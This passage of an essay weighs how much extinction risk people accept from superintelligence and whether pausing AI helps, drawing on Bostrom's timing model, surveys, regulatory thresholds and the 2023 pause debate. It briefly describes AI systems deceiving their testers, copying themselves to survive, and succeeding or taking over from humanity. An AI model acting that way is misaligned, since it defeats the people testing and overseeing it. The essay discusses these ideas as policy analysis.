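Under this rule, the choice of whose lives to count matters only at some levels of risk. With these rates, a planner who counts only living people launches immediately if the risk is below 20%, while one who counts humanity's future does so only if it is below 1%. At 10%, the median answer in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the first planner would launch immediately and the second would wait about 23 years. At 0.12%, the sceptics' median forecast in the adversarial collaboration, both would launch immediately.

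Discounting is one of two other assumptions that could narrow the gap. Someone who gives benefits 3% less weight each year should add 3% to *m*. Starting from 40%, the planner who counts living people would then wait about a year, and the planner who counts humanity's future would wait about five. Counting future generations leads to a long delay only if the planner also gives distant benefits nearly full weight.

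The other is medical progress without superintelligence. If doctors learned to keep everyone's death rate at 0.07% a year, a planner who counted only living people and didn't discount would wait about 40 years, longer than the one who counts humanity's future. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, and he models a case where death rates fall that far. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The complaint is fair, because two people who both count only the living could disagree by decades about how long to pause if one of them expects ageing research to succeed without superintelligence.

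### How much do people care about the future?

Few people probably hold either view in its pure form, so another reader tried a compromise in which living people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. We can apply a similar compromise to the waiting rule. If the living accept a chance of reaching a successful launch that is a tenth lower than their best, the wait in the example grows from 7 years to 17, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 20% to about 7%. Giving the future this fairly small weight removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk.

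*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's 2026 reply to Bostrom, argues that people's real concerns are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's model. Häggström cares about future generations, and the model gives that no weight. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other, but only about others who are alive now. He expects this to roughly cancel out, since grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who want haste for their grandparents' sake. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they'd accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than say 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they are confused about what is good for them.

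Häggström is also angry about how the paper is framed. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and leaves the impersonal view for later. Häggström says this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will use to justify racing ahead, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for what he publishes first. But Bostrom had already mostly worked out the impersonal view in earlier work, and he told another critic that following a theoretical position to its conclusions is normal academic practice.

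In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some readers defended the person-affecting view more strongly than Bostrom did. One argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, citing falling birth rates, political debate that is mostly about people already alive, and people's continued choice of cheap fuel over protecting the climate. A critic agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic also thought that if earlier generations had followed the model, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably gone extinct.

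The critic's distinction between limited weight and no weight matters here. Falling birth rates and fossil fuel use show only that people give the future limited weight, and the compromise calculation suggests that even a small weight can more than double the delay.

Other defenders denied that the person-affecting view is selfish, since following it means helping billions of strangers. They added that creating new happy people isn't obviously a better use of altruism while existing people suffer. One defender objected that if 10²³ or more potential people count, the interests of everyone alive become negligible, and called that a ghastly moral stance. The same person admitted that the case for speeding up AI depends in large part on the risk being low. So even someone who rejects the impersonal view completely may change their mind about a pause if their forecast of the risk changes.

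### Who gains and who bears the risk?

Bostrom's model uses an average person, but real people would want different launch dates. Suppose the risk is again 40%, falling by 10% a year, and a grandfather has about 10 years left to live while his granddaughter has about 60. If we treat their death rates as constant, his is 10% a year and hers is 1.7%.

| Launch | Grandfather's chance of benefiting | Granddaughter's chance |
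|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 60% |
| After 10 years | 31% | 72% |

He does best if the launch is immediate, and she does best if it is about ten years away. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and expects people who are old, sick or poor to favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and he thinks this would generally shorten the best delay.

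This argument assumes that the worst off would get the benefits. One reader asked why the model assumes everyone would live longer, when access to treatment is unequal today. Suppose only a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. The average is 176 years, and the go/no-go rule allows a risk of up to 77%. For nine people in ten, the launch brings a chance of death and no extra life, so the highest risk worth taking for their own sake is zero. Under Fischhoff's standard, that a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society, this launch would be unacceptable at any level of risk.

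Another reader raised a different objection, to a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. So the go/no-go model, like Jones's, treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of humanity, here with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. The reader thought nearly everyone would call the second option horrific. But the survivors could have descendants, so anyone who cares about future generations should find the first option even worse. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that the second option produces very unequal outcomes, and some people consider inequality bad in itself.

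### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who approaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But the heads of AI companies, unlike the driver, haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

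The same omission is easy to see in Bostrom's surgery analogy, because surgeons need their patients' permission. He answered a similar objection by saying that the patient makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the options to inform it.

It is hard to say how a whole planet could give permission. Häggström discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person has a veto, no large project can ever go ahead. Without that veto, some people bear a risk they haven't agreed to, so "informed consent" is the wrong name. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit, and asks instead for democratic approval through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. A majority could still outvote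 the people with the most to lose, so majority consent addresses legitimacy better than fairness.

People who are dying could make a parallel complaint about a pause, because nobody has asked whether they agree to wait for a cure. Readers of Bostrom's paper argued over whether the two cases are alike. One compared a government that halts AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. Another replied that harming people is different from failing to help them. A patient can sue the factory that gave her cancer, but not the agency that turned down a research grant.

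The first reader thinks that a pause and a launch can both cause deaths, and that we only need to compare the totals. The second thinks that imposing a risk needs special justification, and someone who agrees might support a pause even if launching immediately would raise everyone's life expectancy.

### Spending more without waiting

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments apply to road safety, already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes, without relying on the impersonal view. Fully following the argument from future generations would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people today, which voters in a democracy wouldn't accept. Shulman and Thornley thought a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as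 one based on the far future.

US agencies value a life at $10 million. A programme that cut the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 340,000 of the country's 340 million people in expectation, which is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans now alive. Jones's main estimate of how much to spend on AI safety, which also counted only people already alive, also supports spending heavily.

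However, while government spending on AI safety makes present people poorer, a government halt to AI also leaves some of them to die before the cures arrive. Someone who counts only present people could therefore favour an enormous safety budget and a short pause, or no pause. Shulman and Thornley's argument shows that such a person should take a small risk of catastrophe seriously, but not that she should wait 37 years.

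### If AI takes over, is the future lost?

The discussion so far has assumed that human extinction would end everything valuable, but AI systems might outlive us. If their civilisation were worth having, the loss from human extinction could, on an impersonal view, be much smaller than *Astronomical Waste* suggests. Bostrom's largest estimates in that paper included minds running on computers, so they didn't assume that value requires biological bodies.

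The economist Robin Hanson regards AIs as a kind of descendant, because we build them and fill them with our culture. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that much of the worry about AI is really worry about change. Our biological descendants would also come to differ from us in values and habits, just as we differ from our distant ancestors, and they too would gain power at the expense of older generations. He thinks singling out AIs as a threat because they are different resembles ordinary human prejudice against outsiders. He expects gradual change, with many AIs competing and trading under laws, as people and companies do now, rather than a sudden violent takeover.

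Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, goes further and welcomes the succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it is inevitable:

- Humanity has no single government or shared view that could hold the technology back.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
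- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will tend to gain resources and power.

The successors could be AIs or people enhanced by AI. Sutton sees them as part of a larger shift in the universe, from living things that copy themselves to things that other minds design. He said people can choose whether to think of AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered Hanson in a series of essays, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He agrees that being made of silicon, or being different, is no reason to fear or mistreat anyone, and he hopes people will treat AIs decently if they turn out to have interests of their own. But he thinks Hanson's comparison leaves out what the AIs might do. If our children murdered us and took our property, we wouldn't call it a normal change of generations. A person can object to AIs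 doing the same without claiming human values must control the whole future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different objection in *Value Is Fragile* (2009). He would welcome a future full of strange minds, but he thinks the values that make such a future worthwhile are complicated, and that an AI could miss one of them and ruin the rest. An AI with all of these values except a sense of boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Bostrom raised a related worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), that a civilisation of brilliant machines might contain no conscious beings to enjoy it.

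Carlsmith worries that if small differences in values ruin the future, as Yudkowsky argues, then other humans are dangerous too, and each of us has a reason to seize control before they do. He would put more trust in tolerance and in rules that let beings with different values live together. Hanson could accept much of that. He and Carlsmith disagree more about whether AIs would keep such rules once they no longer needed to.

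This dispute is partly factual, since Hanson expects continuity, Yudkowsky expects a sharp break, and nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious. It is also about values, because people who agreed on what an AI civilisation would be like could still disagree about whether it made up for the end of humanity. Someone who thinks it would may not count a takeover as doom, and so may report a lower p(doom).

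Someone who finds AI successors acceptable may still support a pause. Under the starting values in the rule for weighing a pause, a five-year halt cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the loss exceeds about 83 years of benefit. Suppose someone values the future at 100,000 years and thinks there is a 99% chance that AI successors would make equally good use of it. The expected loss is still 1,000 years, so she should support a pause to make a bad succession less likely. To oppose it on these numbers, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the successors, or think they would be better than we are. Sutton has another reason to reject a pause, since he doesn't believe anyone could hold the succession back.

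On the person-affecting view, however, only people now alive count, so even a magnificent AI civilisation would not make up for killing them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accordingly gives no credit for a future without us. Someone who accepts a high risk for the sake of longer human lives may oppose a pause, and so may someone who accepts it because they think the AIs would be worthy heirs. But the first would regard the second's best outcome as a disaster if nobody now alive survived.

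## How much catastrophe risk do people say they would accept?

Economists infer how much risk people would accept from what they pay for safety. Hardly anyone has asked people directly. Pollsters usually ask how likely an AI catastrophe is or how fast AI should advance, and only a few individuals have named the highest probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. We therefore have to infer much of the rest from answers to other questions.

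### The Faust parameter

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave one of the few explicit figures. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He had in mind an AI that could prove the deepest open theorems, find the true theory of quantum gravity and explain consciousness. He wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

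Some readers took the 2% for a forecast. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that it was only the risk he would accept. He then gave a forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction.

Aaronson stated his probability of doom separately from the most risk he would accept, so we can change one without changing the other. A commenter on the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below 30%. If Aaronson adopted 30% and kept his ceiling, the risk would be fifteen times what he would accept. Probability would then be a crux for him, at least if answers to great questions were all AI had to offer.

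Aaronson's actual reasons for going ahead were broader. He thought AI was at least as likely to be central to saving humanity as to ending it, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from causes such as nuclear war and climate change well above 2%. If AI prevents as many catastrophes as it causes, building it adds no risk overall, and even someone with a Faust parameter of zero could agree to build it. Aaronson favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". He was spending that year working on safety at OpenAI.

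Like Jones's cutoffs, the Faust parameter applies to a choice between now and never, so it doesn't settle whether to pause AI. It also leaves out cures and economic growth, for which someone might accept more risk. In *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson wrote that he has no belief system for deciding such questions.

In the first post, Aaronson also asked whether wonder should outweigh fear until AI's concrete harms reached, say, 0.001% of what society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters. The World Health Organization counts about 1.2 million road deaths a year, so that limit would be roughly a dozen deaths. A 2% chance that everyone dies is equivalent, in expectation, to 160 million deaths. Unlike the 2% limit, the lower one counts only harm that has already happened, so a regulator who used it alone would do nothing about a danger that gave no warning.

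### Similar forecasts, different choices

Several well-known people put the risk from AI at around 10% to 25% but have done quite different things about it.

| Person | Stated risk | Year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go very badly | 2025 | Runs Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% that AI ends humanity | 2024 | Runs an AI company |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade | 2026 | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
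| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% that AI causes extinction within 30 years | 2024 | Left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% that AI turns out catastrophically | 2023 | Called for a pause and founded a non-profit safety laboratory |

In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" but gave no percentage.

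Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable. His own forecast is about 20%, so he could lower it a great deal and still want AI companies to slow down.

Among the developers, Musk may have come closest to saying how much risk he would accept. In March 2024 he gave his 10–20% estimate and added that the probable good scenario outweighed the bad one. He could have meant that the benefits justify a risk of that size, or only that the good outcome is more likely. When his company launched a new model in July 2025, he said he expected AI to be good for humanity but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. His reasoning is a bit like Aaronson's bargain, with the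 reward being to satisfy his curiosity.

If a developer predicts a 20% chance of disaster and keeps building, we can't infer that she would accept a 20% risk. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20% if her company continues and 21% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. She faces at least a 20% risk either way, and continuing lowers it by one point, so she would continue even if no benefit could persuade her to accept any extra risk.

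We would learn more from her view of a halt that bound everyone. If she thought it would cut the risk from 20% to 5% and still opposed it, she would be accepting 15 percentage points of risk to get AI's benefits or to avoid the halt's other downsides.

In a series of filmed interviews with current and former AI lab staff, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced AI's risks, according to SMARTmania. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

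People who share a worry about AI can also disagree about whether to stay at an AI company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Hubinger publicly affirmed Coxon's concern while still Anthropic's head of alignment.

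People who work at AI laboratories have a financial incentive to believe that their presence makes AI safer. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. She and her colleagues may be entirely sincere and still be biased.

Later that month Amodei called for the industry to slow development, and Altman and Musk agreed. We would expect this from developers who dislike the risk but don't want to stop alone. Their statements are weaker evidence of that dislike than a halt would be, because they gave up nothing by making them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the proposal was not enough. He thinks the companies could stop unilaterally and exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem. If one company's restraint would reduce the risk even when others continue,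 a developer who understands this and continues anyway accepts more risk than she admits.

Calling for a slowdown doesn't prove that a person has a low tolerance for risk, either. Like Jones's planners, she may be willing to take a large risk but prefer to wait until it is smaller.

### How fast do people want AI to go?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents were told to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". Under that assumption, developers can't justify continuing by saying that rivals would carry on without them, so the answers are better evidence of what people want than their choice of employer is.

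Roughly a third of the researchers preferred slower AI progress, though few wanted it much slower. Slightly more preferred faster progress, and about a quarter chose the current speed.

These answers still reflect both forecasts and tolerance for risk. A researcher might choose "somewhat slower" because she thinks the risk is large, because she thinks it is small but not worth taking, or because she expects the extra time to be useful. To separate these reasons, we would need to compare the speeds preferred by people who gave the same probability of extinction, but the paper doesn't break down preferred speed that way.

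Researchers may have become more cautious since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. So at least about a quarter of respondents found the danger plausible but didn't choose a slowdown, though some of them may have wanted to stop altogether. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. The two reports may well describe the same survey. The Cybernews survey can't establish a trend since 2023,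 because it was small and asked a different question.

Polls of the public allow a similar calculation. Public First asked 2,064 American adults about AI for Politico in September 2026, a few days after the warnings from Anthropic staff were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results:

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | What to do about AI development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
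| Almost certain | 17% | Pause it | 48% |
| Significant | 20% | Continue it | 31% |
| Moderate | 26% | Don't know | 22% |

The report doesn't break down support for a pause by perceived risk, but its totals let us work out some minimums. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and only 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't support a pause. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% supported a pause without rating the risk that high.

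But one person may use "moderate" to mean a 1% risk and another to mean 30%. Someone who sees a moderate risk may also oppose a pause partly because they doubt it would work.

Supporters of the two main parties differed slightly more over the pause than over the danger. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 61% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause, compared with 72% and 58% on the other side. The Blaze suggests that the parties' positions may have influenced the answers, since Bernie Sanders had just proposed a ban on superintelligence and Trump had rejected it because he wanted America to lead the race.

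People who see a large risk from AI don't always make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from early summer. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did name AI. So about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely named AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else.

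One explanation is that voters don't care. They may also think that politicians can't do anything about AI, or that rent and medical bills are more pressing this year. Some may have clicked "likely" without believing it very firmly. If 27% of Americans expected extinction and accepted it, they would be tolerating a far higher risk than Aaronson or even Musk has suggested. It would also be odd for nearly half the country to ask for a pause three months later.

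Pollsters get much more cautious answers when they offer safety as a condition. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter. The Institute reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Taken literally, "proven safe" means a tolerance close to zero. But the phrase leaves out what people would give up while waiting for proof, and most people would probably also want a new medicine to be proven safe.

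### Weighing benefits against risks

A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), asked less directly. It surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them on how likely they were within ten years, how risky they would be for that person, how useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall.

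The researchers then estimated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted the overall verdict. Benefit counted 3.19 times as much as risk for experts and 1.95 times as much for the public. Experts therefore seem to give risk less weight relative to benefit than the public does, which looks like a difference in acceptability.

The experts also saw AI differently in the first place. On a scale from −100% to +100%, they rated its risk at 19% and its benefit at 15%, while the public rated them at 35% and −5%. The average verdict was −4% among experts and −20% among the public. To see which difference matters more, we can put each group's ratings through the other group's formula:

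| | With the experts' ratings | With the public's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' weighting | −4% | −20% |
| Public's weighting | 0% | −20% |

Giving the public the experts' weighting changes nothing. Giving them the experts' ratings closes the whole gap and slightly more. Although the two groups do weigh risk and benefit differently, they disagree about AI because they see different risks and benefits. (The weightings here include a small baseline, because experts tended to be slightly negative about a development even when they rated its risk and benefit as neutral.)

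This is one of the few studies to measure both factors in the same people, but its result may not extend to catastrophe. The risk ratings are impressions of personal danger from mostly ordinary developments. The experts' 3-to-1 weighting across scenarios about jobs and medical diagnosis doesn't mean that they would gamble on extinction at those odds. The experts were also a convenience sample, 77 of them from Germany. Among the public, people who rated AI as riskier usually also rated it as less useful (a correlation of −0.64), which makes it hard to tell how much each rating contributed to their verdicts.

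### Explicit limits in other industries

Some regulators of dangerous technologies have written down how much risk they will tolerate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe damage to the core. If the world's roughly 440 reactors all just met that benchmark, such an accident would happen about once every 23 years. The commission accepts this risk partly because a damaged core may release little radiation, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its benchmark for a large early release is ten times stricter.

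Aviation regulators require any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. They worked this out from the accident record:

1. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible failures of this kind, so each could have a hundredth of that total.

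The starting point was therefore the level of safety that airlines had already achieved and passengers had tolerated. Starr used accident statistics in much the same way.

Some physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. He also wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Hans Bethe, who had checked the calculations, later said there had never been such a probability, because the physics ruled the event out. The limit Compton remembered was still almost 7,000 times lower than Aaronson's, even though Compton thought the alternative might be defeat by Hitler.

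The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that AI developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is below something like one in 100 million a year, which is about one in a million over a century.

### Thresholds for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that a model may not have unless its developer adds safeguards. The paper recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because nobody could yet estimate the risks reliably.

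Companies and governments have mostly adopted the second kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and each could choose its own. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, based on measurable levels of capability, but sets no maximum probability. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but the law doesn't specify how small the probability has to be.

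Some developers have published numbers, but not for the chance of a disaster. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 of certain dangerous requests. A company can measure that rate before it releases a model, but to turn it into a probability of mass death, it would also need to know who sends such requests and what they could do with the answers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they state their risk tolerance in numbers, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. One developer scored zero because the assessors found no explicit or implicit risk tolerance. The developer already gave its risks numerical scores, so it could have named the score at which it would stop. The assessors also found no evidence that it had consulted the public or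 regulators about what to tolerate. A capability threshold still involves a judgment about acceptable risk, but outsiders can't compare that judgment with their own unless the company states it.

### Do accident limits carry over to extinction?

Risk limits for reactors and aircraft allow some accidents. After a crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it, so these accidents also make later flights safer. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Aviation regulators also used the record of past crashes to work out what accident rate was achievable, and no such record exists for human extinction.

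Scaling the limits up doesn't work well either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is higher than one in 5,000 a year. If the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than one in 800 billion a year. The Dutch guideline for chemical sites tightens faster. It allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and the limit becomes a hundred times stricter each time the death toll grows tenfold. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 60 billion trillion a year. The gap between the two results comes mostly from a value judgment about how much worse deaths are when they happen together, which also made a large difference to Jones's cutoffs.

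It may be better to compare the new risk with risks people already face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this in its goal that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of sudden accidental death. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's long survival to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000. Applying the same 0.1% limit to that estimate would allow an added risk of one in 87 million a year, which is close to Russell's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimate is an upper bound and the true natural risk may be much lower.

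The argument over p(doom) hardly matters under Russell's standard. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 at 0.12%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about one in 64,000 a year, more than a thousand times his limit. Their forecast includes some outcomes short of extinction, but the risk would meet his limit only if extinction were a tiny part of it. So a sceptic who adopted Russell's limit would have to oppose going ahead, just like someone who puts the risk at 20%. But under Aaronson's ceiling of 2%, the sceptic would go ahead and the person at 20% would not.

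Developers would also find it very hard to prove that they had met such a limit. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that an argument for a tiny probability may itself be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their reasoning is seriously mistaken. If a mistake would mean the risk was 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, and the engineers' figure barely affects it. To bring the overall estimate below one in 100 million, they would have to be almost certain of the theory behind their calculation, and no such theory exists for advanced AI.

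Russell's limit would probably halt the most advanced AI until the science improved a great deal. Supporters may think it should. Aaronson would reply by pointing to nuclear power, where he argues that activists and regulators kept demanding more safety until reactors became too expensive, and that countries burned more fossil fuels instead, with worse results for the climate. A strict limit on one danger can leave people exposed to another. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases or prevent wars could object to Russell's limit on the same grounds, because it ignores those benefits. They would have less reason to object if they expected the cures to arrive anyway, a few decades later.

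## Would a pause lower the risk?

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Almost all the participants thought AI might destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether to pause it. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary published the next month on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

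In the rule for weighing a pause, they disagreed mainly about *e*, the share of the risk that a pause would remove. Some thought *e* was negative, meaning that a pause would increase the risk.

### The 2023 debate

The participants agreed on some of what a working pause would require. Governments would ban the most powerful new models, such as any trained with more computing power than GPT-4. They would track high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause. But nobody would defend the six-month halt that an open letter had requested that spring, although many had signed it. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

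David Manheim wanted a pause that would last until governments had built the institutions to regulate AI. He had in mind an agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would approve small models quickly and check the largest for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that countries should pause large training runs through a multilateral agreement, but went further and defended a complete stop. The case for one is that an AI might trick its testers into thinking it was safe, or be too dangerous to test at all.

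An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory preferred a conditional pause. Regulators would choose a danger threshold in advance, and a company would have to stop when its model reached it. One possible threshold was the ability to do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability. The company could continue once it had shown that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher thought a later pause would be more useful, because safety researchers would have better models to study, and would probably last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. The researcher also thought a conditional pause would be easier to get, since no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

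Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. Nora Belrose opposed pausing altogether because she thought developers were making good progress at getting language models to behave, and that a pause would interrupt that progress and help less careful developers.

Manheim wrote afterwards that Belrose had convinced him most of the differences were "predictive, rather than about values". Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and in most cases the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe. The adversarial collaboration and the podcast study supported the same conclusion. But many members of this forum care a lot about future generations, so the participants probably disagreed less about values than a random group of voters would.

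### What the extra time is for

A pause lowers the risk only if people use the time well, most obviously for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He thought studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now considers the models a "gold mine" for safety research, and believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

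Manheim wanted a pause to allow time to build institutions, which takes longer than six months. One participant in the debate pointed out that countries need a decade or more to convene a climate treaty, and that nuclear arms talks take years to start and another three or four to finish. A government that waits for a clear sign of danger before it starts negotiating may therefore be too late, which counts against relying only on a conditional pause.

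*Pause For Thought* adds that regulators tend to fail by blocking good things along with bad ones. It claims that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented major accidents, largely by preventing new reactors, which is too generous because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened four years after the commission began work. Someone who fears extinction might still gladly accept an overcautious regulator, while someone who mostly fears spam would not.

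Governments and companies could also use the time to develop ways of checking on each other. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Without an arrangement like this, a company that stops can't tell whether its rivals have stopped too, so some of the verification work has to come before a joint pause.

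### How a pause could add risk

A pause could lead to sudden progress once it ends. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop engineers from designing better chips or, for the most part, better algorithms. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a four-year ban companies can buy four times as much for the same money, and they may use all of it at once. If they quickly catch up with where they would have been, the pause has only replaced several small steps with one big jump. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt.

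Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the ban in stages, or by restricting chip development and research as well. The anonymous researcher also thought the jump would be smaller after a late pause, because progress would have slowed by then. The expectation of slower progress has not held up well so far. Amodei says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If he is right, progress without a pause may not be gradual either, and people who value gradual change have a reason to favor slowing down.

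**Losing the lead.** The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose expected that illegal laboratories in countries with a pause would rent computers abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere. She thought that governments that hadn't paused would invest heavily to get ahead, and that as they caught up, countries that had paused would come under pressure to lift the ban quickly.

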